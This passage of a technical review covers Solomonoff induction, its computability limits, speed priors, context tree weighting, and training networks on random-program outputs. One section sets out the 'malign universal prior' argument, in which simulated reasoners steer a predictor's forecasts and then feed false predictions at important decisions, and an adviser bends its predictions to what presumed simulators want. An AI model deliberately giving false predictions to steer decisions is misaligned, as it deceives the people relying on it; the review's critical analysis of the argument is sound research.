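K(policy) + K(environment) − K(universe) + a constant

where K(policy) is the length of the shortest program for any universe in which the agent has that policy, K(environment) is defined in the same way, and the constant is the same for all universes. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, the environment 1,200 and the universe that combines them 1,250, the shared part is about 950 bits. Leaving the constant aside, the universe is 2^950 times more probable than independence would make it.

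The formula is informal because nobody has shown that the prior weight of a universe stays within a constant factor of 2^−K when its machines can consult an arbitrary oracle. The theorem is rigorous. For every universal machine, program encoding, oracle and number of bits, some policy and environment have a link stronger than that many bits, provided there are at least two possible actions and two possible observations. The proof builds the policy and the environment around the same complicated function, and a more general version covers any shared subroutine that an observer could reconstruct from the behaviour of both.

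The theorem shows that strongly linked pairs exist, but not that any particular agent resembles its neighbours. The strength of a given pair's link also depends on the machine, so a pair that shares 950 bits on one machine could share none on another.

Linked beliefs can improve prediction because an agent that has seen how it reacts to a situation can use that to forecast how a similar agent will react, even if it has never seen the other agent there. In the example, the upper limit on total log loss is about 1,250 bits for a predictor with the joint prior and about 2,200 for one that treats policy and environment as independent. But these are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues describe cases in which the link is very strong and both predictors make identical forecasts. They also prove that the joint prior is at least as good on average, but that average weights universes by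 the joint prior itself, so the proof gives someone who doubts the prior no reason to adopt it.

### Reasoners inside simple universes

Some universes that contain intelligent life may have much shorter programs than ours. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the inhabitants of such universes could take control of the Solomonoff prior's predictions. Xu (2020) develops the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

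The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so a program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years and then read its output from some spot inside with little penalty. Xu guesses that the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading the output would together take about 16 bytes. If the inhabitants discovered that their physics is a very short program, they could infer that someone may be using a universal prior that gives their universe weight. They could then work out which spots are most likely to be read, and use those spots to write accurate predictions of what the prior's user will observe. Once their universe had gained enough weight, they could give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it.

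The competing hypothesis simulates our universe and reads the data from the camera or keyboard that supplies it. Our physics may be simple, but specifying one camera on one planet takes many bits. The inhabitants can save some of those bits by concentrating on the cases they care about. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion civilisations use a universal machine that favours the inhabitants, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases would then save 30 to 40 bits of program length. The error bound does not rule this out, because it allows errors at any time.

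One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that stays correct. Xu answers that the program does not need to specify the switch, because it follows from the inhabitants' plans, just as a universe's program does not need to list its wars. Another objection is that inhabitants with opposed aims would cancel one another out. But a universe's weight falls so steeply with the length of its program that a single universe might dominate, and Christiano expects the inhabitants of the others to strike bargains.

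A more serious difficulty is that the inhabitants cannot see how their universe's output is read. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic of Christiano imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Nothing inside the simulated world depends on these instructions, so its inhabitants face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, and greater intelligence would not improve their guess. Christiano accepts that they would be guessing, but replies that hardly any output rules read off a particular camera on Earth either. The inhabitants can ignore the rules they have no way of influencing and aim at many others at once, for example by controlling the most energetic events in their universe or by arranging matter in patterns the size of stars. The dispute then depends on whether the fraction of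 output rules they can successfully target is larger than the fraction that read off the camera. Both fractions are tiny, and neither side has calculated them.

The plan also takes enormous computing power, which the inhabitants might prefer to use for something else. Xu regards how much it takes as an open empirical question. According to the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the plan works only if understanding a predictor well enough to steer it takes less computing power than running it. One participant considers this requirement hardly an obstacle, since most problems have both slow and fast solutions. That is plausible for many predictors, but it still has to be shown for this one.

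*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. An adviser whose predictions settle important decisions could reason that simulated copies of it take few resources to make, and that it is therefore probably one of them. Its predictions would then depend on what it thinks the simulators want. If this is right, a different prior would not remove the problem, because any predictor that reasons about its own place in the world could reach the same conclusion.

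## What a computer can and cannot compute of the prior

A computer can easily draw random sequences from the Solomonoff prior, but no program can always predict how a given sequence will continue. There is probably no fast way to make these predictions even when the program that generates the sequence runs quickly.

### Approaching the prior from below

No program can generate a world that always contradicts Solomonoff's predictor. This means no program can compute the predictor either, because such a program could easily be extended to generate that world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg shows that the argument applies to every prior, so no computable predictor can learn all computable sequences.

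A computer can still approach M(h), the prior probability of a history h. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. Whenever it finds another program p whose output begins with h, it adds the weight 2^−ℓ(p) to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to M(h). But the computer can't determine how far the total is from M(h), because a short program that has written nothing for a trillion steps might yet write h, and there is no general method for determining whether it will.

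Prediction is harder still, because the probability of the next symbol is a ratio of such totals. Suppose that after a day of computing, the total is 0.010 for h followed by a 1 and 0.001 for h followed by a 0, so the forecast for a 1 is 91%. If a slow program then adds 0.020 to the total for a 0, the forecast drops to 32%, and another program could later raise it again.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach these forecasts from below. If one could, another program could write 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because the predictor eventually learns to predict 1s if they continue unbroken. The predictor would therefore lose more than one bit at each of infinitely many 0s in a computable sequence.

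The forecasts are only limit computable, so the user has to stop at some guess without knowing whether it is final. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some computable sequence.

### Sampling is easy, conditioning is hard

Grau-Moya and colleagues identify three infinities in the definition of M: there are infinitely many programs, a program can run forever, and its output can be endless. Their truncated prior limits all three:

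M(h; s, L, n) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum is over programs p of at most L bits whose output begins with h within s steps. Strings longer than n symbols get probability zero. As L, s and n grow, the truncated prior rises to M(h).

A computer can sample from a bounded version of the prior by running one program once. It chooses each bit that the machine reads by a coin toss, up to L bits, stops the machine after at most s steps, and keeps at most n symbols of the output.

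Computing the probability of the next symbol takes far more work. The obvious method is to run every program, discard those whose output conflicts with h, and compare the total weight of the remaining programs that output a 1 next with the total weight of those that output a 0. If L is 100, there are 2^100 possible strings of tosses, so a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

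Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the share of samples beginning with h converges to h's probability under the truncated prior, so one could predict what follows h by collecting samples that begin with it and counting how they continue. But if h has a probability of 2^−60, only about one run in 10^18 produces a match, and matches become rarer as h gets longer. Finding the programs that produce a given output takes far more computation than running a program. Training a network on such samples is an attempt to do much of that work in advance.

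Time is a bigger obstacle than memory. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) describes a version of the prior whose programs can use only a fixed amount of memory, S. A computer can evaluate it with a small multiple of that memory, but may need 2^S steps.

Truncation also removes the guarantee. Programs of at most 100 bits can produce fewer than 2^101 different outputs, so if L is 100, nearly every record of 1,000 coin tosses has probability zero, even though a fair coin is one of the simplest sources. L therefore has to grow with the data. Sterkenburg adds that calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff's is not very informative in itself, because for any computable predictor, someone could design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as a finite approximation.

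### Penalising slow programs

In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it alongside a variant of their own:

S(h) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, h)

where the sum runs over the programs that write h, and t(p, h) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling the running time costs a program as much as one extra bit of length. The penalty is mild for very slow programs, since a simulated universe that runs for 10^30 steps loses only about 100 bits. Schmidhuber's original penalises length twice, so its weights are 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, h), up to a constant factor.

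The dominance argument still works, but the bound now includes the logarithm of the program's running time. If a 100-bit program takes n² steps to write n symbols, the variant's total log loss after a million symbols is at most 100 + 40 = 140 bits, compared with at most 100 bits for Solomonoff's prior. The variant's bound keeps growing, but only logarithmically in n.

Filan and colleagues prove a similar limit on the variant's expected regret for random sources, provided that a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. For Schmidhuber's prior, they prove a logarithmic limit only for deterministic sequences. A program for a particular record of coin tosses has to contain the tosses, and counting them twice adds as much as one bit per toss to the limit on regret, which makes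 the limit useless. It is still unknown whether Schmidhuber's prior predicts random sources well.

Unlike M, both speed priors are computable. In phase i of the algorithm, a program of ℓ bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs run longer and every program's running time doubles with each phase. After k phases, anything still undiscovered can add at most 2^−k to Schmidhuber's prior, whereas the approximation to M has no such error limit.

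The computation is still slow. Filan and colleagues' algorithms take time exponential in the length of the history for Schmidhuber's prior, and doubly exponential for the variant. They also prove, by an argument like Putnam's, that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a polynomial-time program could generate a sequence that differs from the prior's predictions at every step, which contradicts the fact that the predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors on sequences computable in polynomial time.

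Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time for any sequence that some program p outputs in polynomial time. But the running time includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

### Context tree weighting

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published a much faster method, context tree weighting, in 1995. It is limited to sources in which the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, though the number that matter can vary. For example, one coin might generate the next symbol whenever the last symbol was a 1, while after a 0 the symbol before it determines which of two other coins is used. A tree can represent these rules, with a coin of unknown bias at the end of each branch.

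Grau-Moya and colleagues used trees that look back at most 24 symbols. The number of such trees has nearly three million digits, but the algorithm never lists them. For every context c, meaning a string of the most recent symbols, it counts how many 0s and 1s have followed. It uses these counts to calculate C(c), the probability that a single coin of unknown bias would have produced those symbols. It then combines the contexts, starting with the longest:

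P(c) = ½ · C(c) + ½ · P(0c) · P(1c)

The contexts 0c and 1c extend c by one symbol further into the past. The first term covers the case where looking further back doesn't help, and the second covers the case where it does. At the maximum depth, P(c) is C(c). For the empty context, P is the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees. A new symbol affects only the 25 contexts that came just before it, so each update is fast. The factors of ½ act as a simplicity prior because each decision to look further back or stop halves a tree's weight.

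Within this class, the algorithm learns quickly. If the true source has four coins, its regret after a million symbols is at most about 47 bits. But the class leaves out nearly all computable sources. For example, a short program can generate a sequence in which each bit is a 1 exactly when the bits 28 and 31 places back differ, but the last 24 bits reveal almost nothing about the next one. The algorithm therefore loses about one bit per symbol on this sequence for a very long time.

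### One-way functions

Ideally, a fast method would learn every source that runs quickly. Whether this is possible depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, and multiplying two large primes may be an example. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), secure cryptography is impossible without them, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

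Predicting from data requires conditioning the prior on it, which amounts to reversing a function. This function, which is easy to compute, takes a string of coin tosses, runs it as a program for T steps and returns the output. To predict what follows h, one could pick at random from the strings of tosses whose output begins with h. Whatever the chosen program outputs after h would be a sample from the Bayesian forecast. This method is feasible if every easily computed function is also easy to reverse on typical inputs.

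Let M_T(h) be the probability that a universal machine, running a random program for T steps, writes an output that begins with h. Impagliazzo and Levin stated in 1990 that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a randomised algorithm can estimate M_T(h) to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in T, 1/ε and the length of h. The algorithm has to succeed only on average over histories h from an unknown source that can generate them within T steps, and the estimate may fail with a probability proportional to ε.

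They left the details of the proof to a later paper. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) describe their own proof as the first written one. Hirahara and Nanashima also show that, if one-way functions do not exist, a polynomial-time algorithm can produce continuations that closely match the forecasts of a time-limited universal prior. If a fast source has a program of d bits, the expected divergence between those forecasts and the source's true probabilities, averaged over m predictions, is at most proportional to d/m, which resembles Solomonoff's guarantee.

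Strictly, Impagliazzo and Levin's condition is that no function is one-way even "infinitely often", meaning hard to reverse at infinitely many input lengths. If a function were secure at some lengths but not others, fast prediction would work only at some sizes. They conclude that any given level of technology allows "either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both".

If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, one-way functions cannot exist. They might also fail to exist if P and NP differ. In October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). This is still far from polynomial, so the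 result does not settle P versus NP or rule out one-way functions.

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that expand a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator has 2,000 bits of code and a 256-bit seed. Together they form a program of about 2,256 bits, so the ideal predictor makes at most about 2,256 mistakes, however long the sequence is. If the generator is secure, a fast predictor does no better than chance and makes about 500,000 mistakes in the first million bits.

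The program that generates this sequence is short and runs fast, but it is very hard to find. The speed prior would predict the sequence well if anyone could compute the prior. If the program takes 1,000 steps per bit, writing a million bits takes a billion steps, which adds only about 30 bits to the upper bound on the variant's log loss.

Knowing the generator's code doesn't help either, because the security depends only on keeping the seed secret. Someone with all 2,000 bits of code still faces 2^256 (about 10^77) possible seeds. A neural network could train on the generator's output for millions of seeds and still do no better than chance on a new one.

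## Training networks on the output of random programs

A network trained on enough samples from the truncated Solomonoff prior could in principle forecast from that prior without searching through programs, because only the Bayesian predictor minimizes expected log loss on such data.

### Why log loss leads to the Bayesian mixture

In meta-training, one network learns from sequences from many sources. The training program picks a source ν with probability w(ν), draws a sequence s from it, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss on s. It then repeats with a new source. Ortega and colleagues derive what the best possible network does under this procedure.

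Let π(s) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its probabilities for the individual symbols. Its expected loss is

Σ w(ν) · Σ ν(s) · (−log₂ π(s))

where the outer sum runs over the sources and the inner one over the sequences. The network receives only the symbols, never the identity of the source, so π(s) is the same whichever source produced s. We can therefore add up the sources first. The sum of w(ν) · ν(s) over all sources is the Bayesian mixture ξ(s), so the expected loss equals

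−Σ ξ(s) · log₂ π(s) = H(ξ) + KL(ξ, π)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, which is the mixture's own average loss, and training cannot reduce it. KL(ξ, π) is the KL divergence of π from ξ. It equals the network's excess log loss, which is how many more bits the network loses than the mixture over a whole sequence, on average. The divergence is zero if π equals ξ and positive otherwise, so only the mixture achieves the lowest expected loss.

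A network that matches ξ on whole sequences also matches its forecast of each next symbol, for every history that can occur in training.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Each sequence came from a coin whose bias was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After 7 heads and 3 tails from such a coin, the Bayesian probability of another head is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 2/3. When they plotted the network's memory states, the states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of head and tail counts.

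The theorem describes the minimum of the loss. A real network reaches that minimum only if some setting of its parameters reproduces the mixture and gradient descent finds that setting. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

The amount of data also matters. The predictor with the lowest loss on a fixed training set reproduces the frequencies in that set, so a large enough network could memorise the set and give every new sequence a probability of zero. Generating new sequences at every training step avoids this. The theorem also doesn't determine what the network predicts after histories that never occur in training. Ortega and colleagues point out that these predictions, including those on sequences longer than any in training, depend on how the network generalises.

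### The BrainPhoque experiment

If the sources are random programs, the mixture that minimises the loss is the truncated Solomonoff prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this approach with BrainPhoque, their variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A BrainPhoque program works on a row of 200 memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 16. Its seven instructions move one cell to the left or right, add or subtract 1, begin or end a loop, and write the current number to the output. The program `+[.]`, for example, adds 1 to a cell and then writes 1s until the machine stops it. If all seven instructions are equally likely, four random draws produce this program with probability 1 in 2,401.

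The machine stops after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. It picks each instruction at random only when it needs it, so no computation is wasted on parts of a program that never run. It also skips unmatched closing brackets, so every program is valid. The researchers padded outputs shorter than 256 symbols to full length but ignored the padding when they computed the loss, so the training target is the normalised version of the prior.

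The researchers trained five architectures, each in three sizes and from three random starting points. Plain recurrent networks (RNNs) and LSTMs carry a fixed-size memory from one symbol to the next. Stack-RNNs and Tape-RNNs add an external memory, and transformers can access all earlier symbols at once. Training took 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences. For comparison, the researchers also trained these architectures on the Markov sources that context tree weighting (CTW) predicts exactly, and on 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting.

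### How well the networks did

The Markov sources allow the most exact test, because CTW computes the ideal predictions. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer matched CTW's average regret, and the largest LSTM matched or nearly matched it. Plain RNNs and Tape-RNNs did worst.

These averages depend mostly on easy cases. Half of the randomly drawn trees consist of a single coin, and about 70% use at most the previous two symbols. Performance was similar at all tree depths but weaker for contexts of medium length. Contexts of 11 symbols or more were too rare for reliable conclusions.

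Nobody can compute the ideal loss on the BrainPhoque data, so the researchers used an upper bound. For each test sequence, they took the program that generated it, removed instructions that obviously had no effect, and counted log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. The ideal predictor's loss cannot exceed this total, because its prior includes that program. Its loss may be far lower, because other programs generate the same sequence and some may be shorter. All the networks had losses below the bound, although they had no access to the programs. But the ideal loss could be anywhere below the bound, so this result puts no limit on the networks' excess log loss.

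Networks trained on program outputs also did slightly better on other kinds of data. The transformers gained a little accuracy on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers' predictions deteriorated sharply right after symbol 256. Their performance was often ten times worse than that of the other architectures. LSTMs generalized best to the longer sequences. CTW works equally well at any length, so even the transformers that had matched it on short sequences had not learned its general method.

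Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff induction, and the experiments are weak evidence that they do. The networks that matched CTW had trained on Markov sources, so they learned CTW's prior rather than Solomonoff's. The networks that trained on programs were tested on more output from the same machine. Most of that output is very regular, so they could score well by predicting a limited set of common patterns. Even a perfect predictor for this training data would account only for programs that produce their output within 1,000 steps, or about four steps per symbol for a full-length output.

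A network's limited depth and width also restrict the programs it can run. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the most direct way to reproduce the truncated prior would require a network with as many layers as the programs have steps and enough width to represent many programs in parallel. Their largest transformer has six layers. Some computations need fewer layers than steps. A transformer can imitate T steps of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T.

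Chess gives an idea of how much search a network can replace. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes transformers trained on the chess engine Stockfish's scores for positions from 10 million games. They learned to estimate the scores of unseen positions without explicit search, but even with 270 million parameters they did not fully match the engine.

### Choosing which programs to sample

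Most random programs produce poor training data. Only about one BrainPhoque program in 5,000 writes anything irregular, so the 64 million training sequences would include about 13,000 irregular ones. To raise the yield, Grau-Moya and colleagues discarded the programs with boring outputs and fitted a simple model to the rest. The model picks each instruction based on the previous two. It chooses the output instruction about twice as often as uniform sampling does and almost never places a plus next to a minus, since the two cancel out. The share of interesting programs rose from 0.02% to 2.5%, which the researchers report as a 137-fold improvement. As of the January 2024 version of the paper, they had not retrained the networks on the richer sample, so the transfer results above do not reflect it.

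They also give their own proof of Sterkenburg's point that the random input need not come from fair coin tosses, so sampling in this way keeps the prior universal. Let Q be any computable probability distribution over programs that gives every finite string of instructions a positive probability, with that probability shrinking towards zero as the string gets longer. The outputs of programs sampled from Q then have the same distribution as those of some universal machine that runs on fair coin tosses. The proof uses arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, to convert fair coin tosses into samples from Q. It then shows that this converter and the original machine together form a universal machine.

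The conditions are mild but necessary. For example, if the probability of a program fell fourfold with each extra bit, the probabilities would no longer add up properly. The resulting predictor would infinitely often give the next toss of a fair coin a probability below 1/3.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats this theorem as profoundly important because it lets researchers favour useful programs without giving up the convergence guarantee. In practice, the theorem protects less than this suggests, because it concerns the full prior, and a machine that stops after 1,000 steps is not universal however its programs are sampled. Changing Q also amounts to changing the reference machine, and can make some sources much rarer. With 64 million samples, a source that comes up once in a trillion runs effectively has a prior of zero.

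### Richer random data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaces the programs with LSTMs with random parameters. He starts with a pool of sequences, half of which repeat a single character and half of which are random noise. He repeatedly passes some of them through a new random LSTM and puts the results back in the pool, so some sequences go through many LSTMs in a row. He trains a transformer on samples from the pool.

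Bloem proves that repeated passes can approach the universal prior in a limited sense. After n + 2 passes through suitable random LSTMs, the distribution of the outputs dominates that of a universal machine that runs for n steps, because a random LSTM has some chance of computing exactly one step of the machine. But the proof shows only that this chance is above zero, and each extra step adds the same number of bits to the bound on regret. If the chance is tiny, as seems likely, the bound is useless for all but very short computations.

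Bloem trained the transformer on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters, then tested it on unfamiliar data without further training. He compared it with a simple model that predicts each character from at most the last five, using statistics from the same context. The transformer did substantially better on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. It failed to beat the simple model on most of the artificial test sets. One of these repeats a pattern of six new random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. An ideal predictor would have an average loss of half a bit per character on this sequence, but the transformer did not solve it. Bloem concedes that calling his approach universal is "a slight overstatement".

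He also tried BrainPhoque as the source of data, raising its limits on memory, program length and running time up to 250-fold. He suggests that LSTMs may have an advantage because they run efficiently on graphics processors, and so do more computation in the same time, and because the functions they favour may suit natural language. If the second explanation is right, the advantage comes from a prior that happens to fit text, and a more faithful approximation of Solomonoff's prior could do worse.

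*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to choose the programs. This generator is a transformer that writes programs in a language like Brainfuck, and the learner is a transformer that trains on their outputs. Both start with random parameters, and neither trains on natural data. Reinforcement learning improves the generator by making programs that earn a high reward more likely.

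The initial idea was to reward outputs that the learner predicts badly, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by inserting random bytes. The reward is instead based on comparing the gradient that an output produces in the learner with the direction in which the learner's parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. Outputs that the learner already predicts well produce almost no gradient, and noise produces gradients that don't align with past progress, so both should earn little.

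As a baseline, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on programs from a fixed prior that favours short programs. As computing power increased, these networks improved much more slowly on natural data than the self-play learners did. In 164 million programs from the fixed prior, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The self-play generator had produced all of these by round 512.

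Only self-play produced broad in-context learning. Given enough examples in context, the learner almost always reversed strings, looked up associated items and simulated a stack correctly. When the examples were sums of two numbers, it got the lower four binary digits right after about four examples and the upper four after about eight. Networks trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of such learning, which fits the small transfer that Grau-Moya and colleagues measured.

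The learner's loss on text, images, speech, music and DNA also fell predictably as the amount of self-play grew. The researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the experiment was not completely independent of natural data. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues at the scale of modern language models. Networks trained on random grammars still did better than those trained on self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

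The fixed prior and the self-play generator draw on the same space of programs, so access to every computable source evidently does little on its own. The results depended on which programs received the training time. Self-play complicates the link to Solomonoff's prior, because the meta-training theorem assumes fixed source probabilities and the generator changes them throughout training. The learner presumably ends up with a blend of the distributions it trained on. That blend favours programs the learner could make progress on, although a penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from the original preference for short programs.

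Pretraining on synthetic data can also speed up later training on ordinary data. Cowsik and colleagues trained a network of 24.4 million parameters on recorded sounds, starting either from random parameters or from the self-play learner. Starting from the self-play learner reduced the tokens needed to converge from 496 million to 320 million, and on images from 588 million to 421 million. Most of the difference in loss had disappeared by the end of training. Bloem found the same pattern when he continued training on Wikipedia and on Linux source code. His pretrained network reached a similar final loss about a million sequences sooner. Neither comparison includes the compute used for synthetic training, which both papers justify by reusing one pretrained network for many tasks. One would also expect a good prior to help most early in training, since enough data make up for a poor one.

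Other researchers have moved further from random programs. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trains transformers on grids of cells that evolve under random rules, selected for their complexity, and then on text. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares cellular automata with artificial grammars, music and protein sequences as a first stage of training, with random numbers as the control. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs that generate useful training data and scores each one by how well a network trained on its output later performs on a chosen target. This builds knowledge of the target into the prior, which is sensible engineering but gives up Solomonoff's aim of fixing the prior before knowing anything about the data.

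### Text as a source of priors

The meta-training theorem also applies to language models trained on text. Their sources are the processes that produce web pages, books and code, each weighted in proportion to how much text it contributes. English-language news, which no short program could generate, therefore has far more weight than a simple program whose output nobody has published. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage, because text reflects the tasks people care about, while a universal machine may give those tasks very little weight.

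*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large collections of text, code and mathematics as a heavily biased but approximately universal distribution, and predicts that training on them will approach a universal predictor as capacity and data grow. The theorem alone does not support this, because with unlimited capacity and data the network converges to the distribution of its training data. That distribution is universal only if it gives every computable source some weight, and the paper acknowledges that human data do not cover the outputs of all programs.

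A task's weight in the training distribution also limits what a prompt can achieve. If the weight is positive, some prompt will make an ideal predictor's posterior concentrate on the task, but no prompt can do this if the weight is zero. The review lists as an open problem whether a short prompt could always steer Solomonoff's predictor to a chosen task.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for natural data, so researchers often test a model's generality by using it to compress files unlike its training data. In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues did this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text. According to the review, it compressed small image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

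These figures exclude the size of the model, although decompressing the files also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test files total only one gigabyte per type of data. The figures that exclude the model's size are the relevant ones for judging how well it predicts unfamiliar data. But a model that large can hold many special-purpose rules, so good compression does not show that it has a simple prior.

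Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, repeated the test with models small enough for their size to be counted in the compressed total. They trained transformers of up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or on mixtures of these. Each model then compressed one gigabyte of each type of data, taken from collections it had not trained on. With the model's size included, the best result on audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Models trained on several types of data compressed each of them almost as well as models trained on that type alone.

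The small transformers failed to beat standard compressors on types of data missing from their training. For example, a model trained on text and images did well on new text and new images but not on audio. These models had learned the typical statistics of their training data, and little that carried over to other kinds.

It is unclear why Chinchilla succeeded where the small transformers failed. The review places the threshold for transfer somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billions in the models that transferred, but those models also trained on much more text from more varied sources. The self-play learners had fewer than 25 million parameters, yet their loss fell on images and audio they had never trained on. This suggests that the training data matter as well as the size, although a falling loss is a lower standard than beating PNG or FLAC.

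Compressing natural files can show that one predictor is better than another, but not how far either is from the ideal, because nobody knows the shortest possible description of a photograph. With artificial sequences, the ideal loss can be known. For Bloem's reversed bits it is exactly half a bit per character, so any loss above that is the transformer's error.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* divides a network's loss on a source μ into the entropy of μ, the extra loss Solomonoff's predictor incurs by not knowing μ, and the gap between the network and that predictor, which is a Bayesian mixture. According to the review, nobody has useful bounds on this gap for realistic networks, or a scaling law for how the diversity of the training data affects it. The review measures the gap by the network's divergence from the universal prior, averaged over sequences drawn from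 that prior. But the data come from μ, and a network with a small average gap can still predict very badly on a source to which the prior gives little weight.

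## How a small training gap can ruin prediction in rare environments

Li and Teng work out how badly a network with a small average gap can do in a rare environment. They consider a predictor whose average excess log loss per sequence is at most η bits, and a single environment μ that has weight w in the training distribution.

For the exact mixture, the total squared error in μ is at most 0.69 · log₂(1/w). For the approximate predictor, Li and Teng prove a limit of about

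1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The new limit is still finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero in every environment with positive weight. But as w shrinks, 1/w grows far faster than its logarithm. If w is 2^−20 and η is 0.01 bit, the limit is about 14 for the exact mixture and about 11,500 for the approximation.

The term η/w appears because the training loss is an average over sequences. About one training sequence in a million comes from an environment of weight 2^−20, so ten thousand extra bits of loss on that sequence raise the average by only 0.01 bit.

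### Failure after a rare opening

Li and Teng also show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose that μ is deterministic and begins with a string of 20 symbols that no other environment produces. The exact mixture gives this string a probability of 2^−20. Once the string has appeared, the mixture assigns μ a posterior probability of 1 and predicts every later symbol correctly.

A predictor could match the mixture everywhere except on the 10,485 symbols after this string, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each even though the sequence has become easy to predict. Each of these predictions adds one bit of log loss when the string appears, which happens with probability 2^−20, so together they add just under 0.01 bit to the average log loss. In μ the string always appears, and each of these predictions has a squared error of 1/2, so the total squared error is about 5,200.

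This requires the rare opening. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that if a history has raised μ's probability by some factor, an error after that history can count for exactly that many times as much in μ as in the average. The factor is 1 before any data and 2^20 after the 20-symbol string.

In the universal mixture, other programs can produce the same opening. A fair coin, for instance, produces any given 20-symbol string with probability 2^−20. Li and Teng therefore use openings made of m 1s, a 0 and then m symbols with no short description, followed by 0s forever. The number of 1s determines the opening's length, so no such opening is the beginning of another, which keeps the mixture's probability for the opening within a constant factor of w. The construction works for infinitely many environments, and the extra error is proportional to η · 2^K.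 The constant depends on the universal machine and could make the error much smaller than 5,200 in this example.

A gap of 0.01 bit is realistic for easy training distributions. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports gaps of around 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits, over 256 symbols for networks trained on coins whose bias changes at unknown times. On sequences that short, the total squared error cannot exceed 512. But in one environment of this weight, guessing at random for all 236 symbols after the 20-symbol opening would add only 0.0002 bits to the average, so a network with a gap of 0.01 bit could be guessing at random in 44 such environments.

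The predictor in Li and Teng's proof matches the universal mixture everywhere else, so no computer could run it. Suwandi shows that computable predictors can fail too. For each of these environments, some finite table of probabilities predicts about as badly over a long enough sequence. The table may be enormous, however, and Suwandi leaves open whether limits on size, running time or the learning procedure would rule out such failures.

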